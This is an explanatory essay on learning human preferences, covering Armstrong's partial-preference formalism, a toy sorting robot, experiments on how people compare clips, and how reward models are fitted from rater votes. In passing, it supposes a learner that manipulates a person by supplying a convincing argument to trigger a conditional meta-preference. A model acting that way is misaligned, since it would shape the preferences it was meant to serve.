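- There is a set of all possible *worlds*.
- A mental model contains variables called *properties*. When Ana thinks about dinner, they might be the dish, whether her brother is coming and who washes up.
- A *set of states* specifies values for some properties and leaves the others open. "Curry, with my brother there" leaves the washing-up open. Combinations such as "curry or soup" also count.
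- *Grounding* maps each set of states to a set of worlds, so that "with my brother there" picks out the worlds in which he is actually at the table.
- A *judgement function* J takes two sets of states and returns a number.

J is *partial*, so it may have no value for most pairs, though it must have one for at least one pair. It is also *antisymmetric*, so J(s, s′) = −J(s′, s). If J(curry, soup) = 2, then J(soup, curry) = −2. The sign shows which set of states Ana prefers. The size is the preference's *weight*, or intensity, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define. A value of 0 would mean indifference, while no value means that Ana's model doesn't compare the two.

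Armstrong's example is gossip about which of four friends are sleeping together and who knows about it. Someone who values honesty may judge a situation worse if one friend believes a lie about two of the others, with everything else the same.

Grounding is a large problem in its own right, because it requires finding the activity in Ana's brain that stands for her brother. Armstrong proposes treating this as an empirical question. If some internal variable reliably predicts whether her brother is in the room, it can stand for him. But a sufficiently complicated variable could be made to match almost anything, so he also wants to limit which variables count.

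### Short questions that come first

Ana considers very few comparisons at any one time. While she is choosing dinner, she isn't thinking about her taste in music, although she could describe it if asked. To include such preferences, Armstrong uses *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short events, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that would lead her to use a mental model and make a judgement in it, whether or not she says it aloud. Her preferences around a given time are the judgements she would make in response to all such events over a short period, perhaps a week.

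The event must be short because a long conversation could create the preference it was supposed to reveal. It must also come first in the period, so that no earlier question has influenced Ana. Only one question can come first, so if a learner has 60 questions, the definition depends on what she would think in 60 alternative weeks, each beginning with a different question. Armstrong accepts that nobody could test a person on all these events, and he expects an AI to estimate the results.

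*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the problem with questions about a violin. In reality, an AI could ask one or two of them before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted the later answers. A reader asked whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones, since people usually think longer about a subject as the questions continue. The definition doesn't settle this. Armstrong chose first reactions to stop a learner from influencing the preferences it measures, but a first reaction can be free of such influence and still be poorly considered.

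Some of the questions would be new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Another reader asked whether such a question reveals a hidden preference or forces a choice that the person later defends to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that it does a bit of both. He expects answers to new questions to contradict each other more than answers to familiar ones do, but not to be random. He thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. He would also give less weight to judgements about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply.

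A question can also lead to a chain of reasoning with several comparisons. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes this from a single comparison, using the example of a choice between saving a relic and saving lives. Someone who thinks only that no object is worth a human life, or only that a relic millions have worshipped is worth a few lives, has made a single comparison in a single model. Someone who goes back and forth between the two thoughts has formed a composite preference, which a learner would first have to break into its parts.

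### Three versions of the definition

For calculations, Armstrong needed a simpler description of a partial preference than the full judgement function. He gave the first in March 2019 in *Partial preferences and models*, which divides a world's variables into a foreground y and a background z. A partial preference picks two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and holds that

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every background z.

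When Armstrong considers whether to walk or run home, the foreground might be how tired he is and whether he will be late to meet a friend. Sweden's GDP and the distance to the Voyager 2 space probe are in the background. They are irrelevant only while they stay within a reasonable range, since he would run differently if the probe were about to hit him, so "every background" means every background within that range.

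This version allows only two foreground values, so it can't express "the more people smile, the better". It can rank three smiles above two, or two above one, but not both in one preference. In July, *Toy model piece #1* replaced it with a *preorder*, a relation ≤ that is transitive and holds between every world and itself. If w(n, v) is a world in which n people smile and v describes everything else, then

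w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m.

This is a ceteris paribus preference. One reader pointed Armstrong to CP-nets, while noting that they don't produce a utility function, which he wanted.

Suppose between zero and three people can smile. For each background v there is a chain of four worlds. Number them k = 0, 1, 2, 3 from worst to best, and let n be the number of links between neighbours, here 3. The utility is 2k − n:

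| People smiling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Worlds that the preference doesn't mention get 0.

Not every preorder consists of separate chains, so Armstrong gives a general method:

1. Merge worlds that form a cycle into a single point. His example of a cycle is a belief that Australia's cities get nicer as one goes clockwise around the coast. Every city in the cycle gets the same utility.
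2. Draw a link between two worlds if one is better and no other world lies between them.
3. Within each connected group of worlds, choose the utilities that minimise Σ (U(w′) − U(w))², where the sum runs over all links and w′ is the better world in each.

The minimisation has three constraints. A better world can't have a lower utility than a worse one, the gaps must add up to twice the number of links, and the utilities must add up to zero. Without the second constraint, the method would give every world the same utility. The smiles have three links, so their gaps must add up to 6. Equal gaps of 2 give a sum of squares of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so the method returns the values in the table.

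Armstrong's method supplies the equal gaps when nobody has measured the spacing. "The more people smile, the better" doesn't imply that the third smile adds as much as the first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would measure the spacing.

He soon became dissatisfied with preorders because they allow too many structures and need this complicated minimisation. In September, *Toy model piece #4: partial preferences, re-re-visited* returned to the idea of changing one feature. It redefined a partial preference as a map l that takes a world x to a worse world l(x), with no two worlds mapping to the same one. In the smiles example, l(x) is x with one fewer person smiling. Applying l repeatedly takes three smiles to two, then one, then none, where the chain ends.

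The only possible structures are now chains and cycles, so a single preference needs no minimisation. Worlds in a cycle are equally good, and in a chain each step is worth the same amount. Armstrong rescales each chain so that its best and worst worlds differ by 1, which makes each extra smile worth a third. The map doesn't determine how worlds in different chains compare.

The new version also allows backgrounds that limit the feature's possible values. Armstrong's example is a preference for larger populations, which can apply to a village, to Earth and to a civilisation spread across many stars. The first version required every foreground value to be compatible with every background, but a population of 10²⁰ makes sense only for the interstellar civilisation.

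This narrows the range of preferences that a single l can express. A reader asked how to express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since l can't send the apple world to two places. Armstrong would split it into two preferences, apples over bananas and apples over peaches. A preorder can express it as one preference, and the minimisation gives apples 4/3 and the other two fruits −2/3 each.

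### Combining several preferences

Armstrong at first planned to turn each partial preference into a utility function and add the functions together, each multiplied by its weight. *Toy model piece #5* shows why this fails. With dinners in place of his letters, suppose Ana prefers curry to soup, curry to pizza, soup to pizza, soup to porridge and soup to toast, each with weight 1. Each preference adds ½ to the better dinner and subtracts ½ from the worse one. Curry and soup then both total 1, although she prefers curry. If she also prefers soup to cereal, soup moves ahead of curry because she has compared it with more dinners she likes less.

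His replacement treats each weight as a target for the gap between two utilities. For a preference of weight w for one outcome over another, the penalty is

w × (w − gap)²

and the best utility function has the lowest total penalty. (If a preference compares several pairs of outcomes, the method averages the squared differences over the pairs.) The weight appears twice because Armstrong thinks that, in people, a weak preference means both that the two outcomes are close in value and that the person doesn't much mind if the order comes out wrong. He notes that the two could come apart in other agents.

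With soup set at 0, the two methods give:

| Dinner | Adding | Fitting the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0 | 0.67 |
| Soup | 0 | 0 |
| Pizza | −2 | −0.67 |
| Porridge | −1.5 | −1 |
| Toast | −1.5 | −1 |

Fitting the gaps correctly puts curry first. The two methods also disagree about pizza and porridge, which Ana never compared. The adding method ranks pizza last because it lost twice. Fitting the gaps ranks pizza above porridge because Ana's direct comparison of curry with pizza had a weight of only 1, which pulls those two closer together.

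If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outcomes, the penalties don't determine how the groups compare. Armstrong then gives every group the same average utility.

### The robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

In October, *Full toy model for preference learning* applied the whole procedure to an imaginary robot. Blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes, travel along a conveyor belt, and the robot can lift them off and put them on the floor or in bins. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left it with overlapping preferences. It gives slightly different answers when someone rephrases a question, so each preference has an average weight:

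| Preference | Rubes | Bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |

Every blegg weight is 3 lower than the corresponding rube weight except the last, where subtracting 3 would give −1 and weights can't be negative. The robot also dislikes any object moving one step to the right along the belt or off its end, with weight 1. It has preferences between floor tiles with weight 0.001, which the procedure is supposed to discard as noise.

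The rube preferences conflict. If the floor is worth 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x, the first preference calls for a total gap of 20, so x = 10. The next two call for x = 12. The total penalty is

20(20 − 2x)² + 12(12 − x)² + 12(12 − x)²

which is lowest at x = 544/52, or about 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives 8.60. So the robot gains 10.46 for putting a rube in the right bin and 8.60 for a blegg, and loses the same amounts for the wrong bins.

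Since the robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor, nothing connects belt positions to anything else, and the equal-average rule applies. From left to right, a blegg on the belt is worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, and −2 once it has left the room. The combined utility therefore ranks a blegg at the start of the belt above one on the floor, although the robot has no such preference. Armstrong remarks that common sense would give 0, −1, −2 and −3, then −4. The difference has little effect in practice, because the robot can always lift objects off the belt and usually only the penalties for leaving the room matter, which are 2 for a blegg and 4.44 for a rube.

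A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. Armstrong gives the robot two that raise or lower the weights of its other preferences:

- Its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other (weight 1).
- Only preferences that involve the bins should matter (weight 2).

The first meta-preference lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises the matching blegg weight by 1, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18, and 12 and 9 become 11 and 10. The second reduces the weight of every preference that doesn't involve bins by 2. Those weights were 2 and 1, so both fall to zero and all the belt values disappear, including the odd positive ones. Running the calculation again gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. With a weight of 1.5, the first meta-preference would have made rubes and bleggs equal.

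This repair depends on luck. The second meta-preference removes the belt values because they don't involve bins, whether or not they are sensible, so it also removes the reasonable penalty for letting a rube leave the room. This loss matters in Armstrong's last scenario, where strange objects, some alive and some glowing, start to arrive on the belt and the robot can press a button to stop them. With the belt values, a cautious robot that faces a rube glued to a blegg might value the button at up to 4.44 + 2 = 6.44. Without them, the button has no value because the robot can ignore the object without penalty.

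A third meta-preference is about the method for combining weights. It subtracts each weight's standard deviation first, so that preferences the robot reports inconsistently count for less. Used alone, this method gives 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs. The final utility moves closer to these figures the more strongly the robot holds this meta-preference relative to a default weight for the ordinary method. The robot's preferences don't determine that default weight, so the designer has to choose it.

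The robot's meta-preferences are also simpler than most people's. In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong observes that many human meta-preferences are conditional. For example, a person may want to believe a philosophical position if someone makes a very convincing case for it. A learner could exploit this by supplying the argument, so Armstrong would accept such a condition only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could satisfy it.

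Even the robot's preferences can depend on when it is asked. Suppose a second robot does the same job. The first robot doesn't mind in advance which of them sorts an object, but halfway through the shift it cares much more about its own score whenever it is behind. Armstrong represents the later attitude with a smoothed version of the smaller of 2U and U + U′, where U and U′ are the first and second robots' scores. If the first robot has 3 points and the second has 5, another point for the first raises this minimum from 6 to 8, while another for the second leaves it at 6. The procedure needs a rule for whether the early or late answer counts. The designer has to choose by default, though a meta-preference for using one's expected later views could decide it.

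The robot's preferences cover red cubes but not purple ones. The robot could ignore purple cubes, treat each as a fraction of a rube, or put them in one of two spare bins between the rube bin and the blegg bin. All three policies agree on every red cube and blue egg. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how machine learning extends the concept, the designer's defaults, or meta-preferences.

The exercise was a useful test of the procedure. It showed that explicit steps can turn conflicting, incomplete preferences into a single utility function, and it exposed a step that gives silly results. Armstrong suspected afterward that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. But he had assumed the hardest parts. The robot's symbols already refer to the right objects, and he stipulated that a machine-learning system would group different phrasings together and discard the floor-tile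 preferences. He had looked for a real trained agent with overlapping models that was transparent enough to use, but found none. Since he also invented the robot's preferences, the result can't show that people have mental models with weights like these, or that anyone could read them out of a brain.

### Objections from readers

One reader of *Toy model piece #1* noticed that the utilities depend on how finely the worlds are divided. Suppose Ana ranks four curries, A < B < C < D, and three soups, X < Y < Z, and has no preference between any curry and any soup. The rule gives the curries −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the soups −2, 0 and 2, so the best curry scores higher than the best soup. Now suppose we add two copies of the worst soup that differ from it by the position of a single atom, and Ana has extremely weak preferences among the worst soup and its copies. The soups now form a chain of five,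 and the best one rises to 4, above the best curry, although neither dish has changed.

Armstrong replied that a partial preference represents one mental model, in which all comparisons have equal weight. The preference about atoms would be a separate partial preference with a very low weight, so the curries and soups would keep their original values. The reader pointed out that this postpones the work until someone combines the preferences, and Armstrong agreed.

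The reply creates another problem if taken literally. The main preference gives 0 to worlds it doesn't mention, so the two copies get about 0 while the original soup gets about −2. The fix is to treat the atom's position as background, so that each copy of X belongs to its own chain of three soups and also gets −2. Ana's mental model can justify this, since it contains soups but no atoms. The method therefore gives stable results only if the learner has already learned which distinctions she makes. The rescaling in the third version helps a little because it keeps long chains from having larger ranges, but an extra world still shifts the values in the middle of a chain.

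Another reader objected to the equal averages. Suppose someone thinks more social connection is better when everyone has food, water and shelter, and that in extreme poverty it is better to live in a country with a good safety net. These preferences concern separate sets of worlds, so each set averages 0. If each set has two worlds, extreme poverty with a safety net gets 1, while a world where everyone's needs are met but people have little social connection gets −1.

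Armstrong responded by adding a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having one's needs met. He stressed that each utility function is only a piece of the total. But the third preference must also be strong enough to put the second world ahead. With equal weights, which he still proposed at that point, the third preference subtracts 1 from the first world and adds 1 to the second, leaving them tied at 0.

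When a reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked again why unconnected groups should have the same average, Armstrong replied that no information distinguished them. But that lack of information is a reason not to rank the groups, and equal averages do rank them, as the blegg on the belt showed. The equal-average rule has the same fault Armstrong criticised in the liposuction example, where a maximiser treats a missing value as zero. A set of utility functions that disagree about the two groups would leave the comparison open, but Armstrong wants a single function because he expects it to stay stable if an AI modifies itself.

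A third objection concerns antisymmetry. If someone prefers an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow, J seems to require opposite signs for the same pair. Armstrong responds by making preferences conditional on circumstances, which may include the entire history of the world. "An apple, after an apple yesterday" is then a different state from "an apple, after an orange yesterday". The definition also refers to a particular time, so today's judgement function can differ from tomorrow's without contradiction. The problem returns if the learner pools a week of hypothetical judgements, because the pool then contains both preferences.

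The reader accepted conditional preferences as an improvement but worried that if people can easily overlook a condition on a choice of fruit, an AI that relies on this formalism might overlook conditions that matter more. A learner can find some missing conditions by repeating a question on different days, but not those that stayed the same throughout.

The weights are also open to doubt. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* observed that people find it hard to use one scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not realize this. Suppose Ana rates every strong preference between 15 and 20, whether it concerns a dinner or her brother's life. The procedure would fit those numbers and produce a utility function in which a few good dinners could outweigh her brother's life. The commenter would prefer a model of people that learns about such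 habits from evidence other than their answers. Armstrong's definition is compatible with this, since a weight belongs to a judgement in Ana's head, not the number she reports. But someone would then have to define what the weight is in her brain, which he has not yet done.

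## Experiments on how people make comparisons

Armstrong's toy model doesn't specify how real people compare things. Several researchers have studied this using short clips. A person watches two clips of a robot or a game character and says which is better, and a learner searches for a reward function that would explain the answers. These questions are very narrow, but the learner still needs a model of how the person gets from a reward function to an answer.

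### Adding up a clip or judging its decisions

Most learners of this kind assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and then follow the logistic choice rule. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the decisions instead. Their measure is *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If nothing happens by chance, then

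regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point. The logistic rule then applies to the difference in regret, and people are more likely to choose the clip with less of it.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination, each step gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 50, so V(start) is 45. In one clip the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each half the time. But the first clip ends where V is 47 and has a regret of 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0, while the second ends where V is 43 and has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

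When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the expected result of each action with the expected result of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket at bad odds therefore has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins, but the summed-reward model ranks buying a winning ticket above buying no ticket.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the game. Each step gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The researchers described these rewards as dollar amounts, let people practise driving, and asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

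Each model's error was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores mean that the probability given to a typical answer (the geometric mean) was 50% for guessing, 54% for summed reward and 57% for regret. Regret did better than summed reward, but neither was much better than guessing, though some of the remaining error may be noise that no model could predict. Clearer evidence that people look beyond the clip comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward. Among these, people still tended to choose the clip that did more for the van's prospects, with correlations of at least 0.3.

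A learner that assumed people compare by regret also needed fewer answers than one that assumed they compare by summed reward. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, it more often found a near-optimal way to drive. With about 180 or more, both always did. But the researchers had added a second batch of pairs to help the summed-reward learner, and without that batch it did worse than driving at random.

The summed-reward learner struggles because different rewards can lead to the same predictions. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the model's predictions don't change. But if a van earns 1 per step instead of losing 1, its best policy is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of answers generated by the regret model would avoid this problem, because they determine which policies are optimal.

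*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by summed reward. The learner then mistakes the negative of each step's regret for that step's reward. On average, this mistaken reward differs from the true reward only by reward shaping, with V as the potential. The mistake can therefore cause trouble only in a new environment, as with Ana's cake.

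### Teaching people to fit the model

If people don't answer as a learner assumes, a designer can change the learner or try to change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers, using the same van game. They showed some participants each clip's summed reward or regret. They taught others to compute one of the two, with practice questions and feedback, and asked some of them to compare clips from an unfamiliar spaceship game.

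For another set of participants, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The wording meant to encourage summed reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the wording for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the percentage of answers that matched a noise-free version of each model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence:

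| Method | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Teach the rule, then change games | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

All four increases for summed reward were statistically significant, as were the first two for regret. But most of the groups were small, and the tests treated each answer as a separate observation even though each person gave dozens. The p-values therefore probably overstate how certain the results are.

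The control groups' preferences were closer to regret than to summed reward in every experiment, which supports the 2022 result. People who learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for those who learned the summed-reward rule. So training can get people to follow summed reward, but many of them will only partly accept the rule.

It is also doubtful that the trained groups were still expressing preferences. The researchers asked them which path had the highest score so far, or which had the highest possible final score, and the rules of the game determine both. Ana has no such score for her dinners. She could apply a similar rule only if she already had numbers for what happens in each clip, and the learner is meant to find those numbers.

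Closer agreement with a model did not guarantee a better reward function. After people learned the summed-reward rule, an algorithm that used their answers still did poorly, apparently because the clips left it unclear whether a constant should be added to the reward. Adding fifty artificial answers of the right kind improved its results. In the spaceship game, by contrast, training people in regret improved the learned reward functions even though it did not change how well people's answers fitted the model.

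### Answers that mix goals with beliefs

To judge where a clip leads, a person needs beliefs about what will happen next, and those beliefs may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model a person who scores a clip by

rewards in the clip + V(end).

This is the bracketed quantity in the regret formula, except that V is now whatever the person expects to follow, correctly or not.

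In a simplified version of one of their examples, a robot stands in cell 2 of a nine-cell corridor with a treasure in cell 8. Each step has a reward of -1, and the treasure has a reward of 20. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4. Ana's brother knows that there is a wall at each end. Ana wrongly believes that a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right, so she thinks cell 1 is only two steps from the treasure.

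| | Clip A | Clip B | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's brother | −1 + 13 = 12 | −2 + 16 = 14 | B, 88% of the time |
| Ana | −1 + 18 = 17 | −2 + 16 = 14 | A, 95% of the time |

They want the same thing but give opposite answers. The summed-reward model doesn't account for beliefs, so it predicts that both of them will choose A 73% of the time. A learner that assumes that Ana chooses by regret and knows about the walls would infer that she values something at the left end, and it might then have the robot push against the wall forever.

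Marklund and Van Roy's learner estimates the reward and the expectations as two separate functions, so Ana's mistake becomes part of the estimated expectations. They prove that this method recovers a person's goals under two main assumptions. Some reward function must represent her preferences over complete futures, and she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after that clip. The proof also requires her to believe that a clip's effects fade in the long run, which is hard to accept if the clip shows something irreversible.

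One experiment tested the learner with two simulated people who had the same goal on a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the person's expectations about what happens next then cancel out. Such a question is a ceteris paribus comparison that holds the future equal, so the faster learning gives designers a practical reason to ask narrow questions. For example, Ana could compare two ways of making the same curry without predicting what she will do with the leftovers.

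Nobody has established whether people judge by regret or by rewards plus expectations. The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same place, nothing happens by chance and the person's expectations are correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made two closely related models predict different answers by adding tunnels that send the van to a random place. In the control group, 65.9% of answers matched regret and 67.8% matched a model based on how the clip changed the van's prospects. With only ten people, that difference is weak evidence. Rewording the question to encourage people to use the second model made their answers fit regret better.

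It matters which model is right. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, a learner may fail to recover their goals whether it assumes they judge by summed reward, regret, or rewards plus expectations.

### Judging people who are tempted or misinformed

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers what people want even when they make mistakes, and compared its conclusions with those of human judges. The program allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and one step per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she switches and takes the $100.

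Suppose a walker can eat at a doughnut shop or at a vegetarian café further along the same road. The doughnut gives her 10 when she arrives and −4 one step later, while the café gives her 2 and then 10, so the café is better in total, 12 to 6. She starts four steps from the shop and six from the café. With k = 1, the doughnut is worth 10/5 − 4/6 ≈ 1.3 and the café 2/7 + 10/8 ≈ 1.5, so she sets off for the café. But when she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 4/2 = 8 and the café only 2/3 + 10/4 ≈ 3.2, so she goes in.

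Evans and colleagues call a walker *naive* if she doesn't foresee this change of mind, and *sophisticated* if she does. A sophisticated walker may take a longer route to avoid the shop. But a walker may also take a detour for other reasons, such as wanting to eat at a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed.

In one example, a walker chooses the doughnut chain on two outings and the café on one. A program that ignores temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. That is only slightly above 50%, which seems right for three observations.

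To see whether people reason in the same way, the researchers showed two groups, 120 people in all, drawings of the direct path that ended at the doughnut shop and of the detour. The participants rated several explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the direct path and avoiding temptation highest for the detour, above a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a preference for doughnuts.

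This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that people share assumptions about when others are irrational. But the judges had already seen two outings that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate beliefs, so temptation was the natural explanation. The walker was also imaginary, so the experiment could show that people agreed with the program, but not that either was right about a real person's preferences.

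More recent work expands the range of mistakes that a learner can allow for. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a method for inferring what drivers tend to overlook. The method reliably recovered the biases of simulated drivers in real road scenes, across 215 combinations of biases with 80 simulated drives for each. The paper leaves tests on human drivers to future work. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is about choosing tasks that reveal the limits of a person's planning.

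*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. If Ana has just taken up cooking, a burnt curry shows little about what she likes. The paper proves that some algorithms can infer her reward function with guarantees if she improves in certain ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

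### When the question shapes the answer

Two well-known lines of research in psychology suggest that people do not always have a preference before anyone asks about it, though all these methods assume that they do.

In a *preference reversal*, two ways of asking about the same options produce opposite rankings. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

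The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear under better conditions, such as real payment, but they reported in 1979 that it did not. In one of their pairs, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Their expected values are almost the same, at $3.86 and $3.85. Choosing one bet is therefore not an obvious mistake, and neither is pricing the other higher, so any error lies in doing both.

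The second line of research concerns *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then handed each person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. In later experiments by the same group, people who had accepted a swap became more likely to choose the substituted face when they saw the pair again.

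Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 by Treiman and colleagues, in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they considered desirable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that such answers are more like survey responses than direct observations of a stable preference.

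Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are short questions meant to bring out a judgement without changing the person much. Choice blindness supports his rule that each question must come first, because what happens after one answer can change the next. It also shows that a learner can't rely on asking people which comparison they made in their heads, since they may sincerely describe one they never made.

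Preference reversals are harder for the definition to handle. "Which bet would you rather have?" and "What would you sell each bet for?" are both short, and each can come first in its own hypothetical week. If the answers rank the bets in opposite orders, the learner has two first reactions to the same pair of bets. It could average them, as Armstrong's robot example does with different phrasings, but the result would depend on how many questions of each kind it included.

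The damage is probably limited, however, because the bets in Grether and Plott's pair paid almost the same on average. A reversal there does not suggest that people would reverse a choice between a certain $4 and a certain $16. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise hold that people have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. A designer could therefore start with comparisons that give the same result in several formats, and treat a reversal as a sign that the person may not have a settled preference yet.

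### From games to weightier values

The van game is useful because the researchers taught every player the rewards, so they knew what the players were trying to achieve. They could compare each answer with a model's prediction. They could also treat a preference for hitting the sheep as a sign of confusion and remove that person's answers. Nobody has a list of correct answers for people's real values, so a learner that discards answers its designers find strange may discard preferences it was supposed to learn.

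The game therefore tests how people apply a goal they are given. It can't show whether their own values have the form of a reward function. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to move closer to her ageing mother. She can't practise the move first, and its results will take years to appear. She may also be unsure what she is trying to achieve, which none of the van's drivers had to work out.

It is hard to predict whether answers about serious matters would be more stable or less stable. Ana may have thought about her mother for years and hold a firm view, or the conflict between her duties and her own plans may make her answers vary from day to day. In a 2012 survey of moral opinions, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69% of the participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said moments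 earlier. But endorsing a sentence on a clipboard has no real consequences, and someone who fails to notice a reversed answer about, say, the treatment of refugees might still refuse to act on it. Experimenters can't ethically settle this by making people choose with real lives at stake.

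## Trained systems that learn from pairwise comparisons

Developers of language models also collect comparisons from people, on a much larger scale than these experiments. They show a rater a prompt, which is the text a user typed, and two of the model's answers, and ask which answer is better. This judgment, by one rater about one prompt, is the most widely used narrow fragment of human preference.

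The method dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and his colleagues used comparisons of short clips to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Christiano also drew the distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a reward. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can't look up which poem is better the way it can look up who the president of the United States is.

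### From votes to a trained model

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for a curry recipe, the chatbot writes answers A, B and C, and 30 raters compare each pair:

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 23–7 | 20–10 |
| B against C | 23–7 | 20–10 |
| A against C | 21–9 | 24–6 |

The developer gives each answer the score that makes these votes most probable under the logistic choice rule. If we differentiate the logarithm of that probability with respect to A's score, we get A's actual wins minus its expected wins. This derivative is zero at the best fit, and the same holds for B and C, so each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins, which are 44 for A, 30 for B and 16 for C.

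Scores of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and 0 satisfy this condition. They give A odds of 2 to 1 over B and 4 to 1 over C. A's expected wins are therefore 20 + 24 = 44, B's are 10 + 20 = 30, and C's are 6 + 10 = 16.

The scores depend only on each answer's total wins. If A had beaten B 30–0, B had beaten C 30–0 and C had beaten A 16–14, the totals and the scores would be the same, even though the majority preferences would now form a cycle.

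In practice, the developer trains a neural network, called a *reward model*, to produce the scores from the text, so that it can also score answers nobody has compared. The next step is to train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average score − β × (divergence from the original model).

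The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities of the answers are from the old ones. A smaller β allows a larger change. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If A, B and C were equally likely at first, β = 1 makes their probabilities 57%, 29% and 14%, and β = 0.5 makes them 76%, 19% and 5%.

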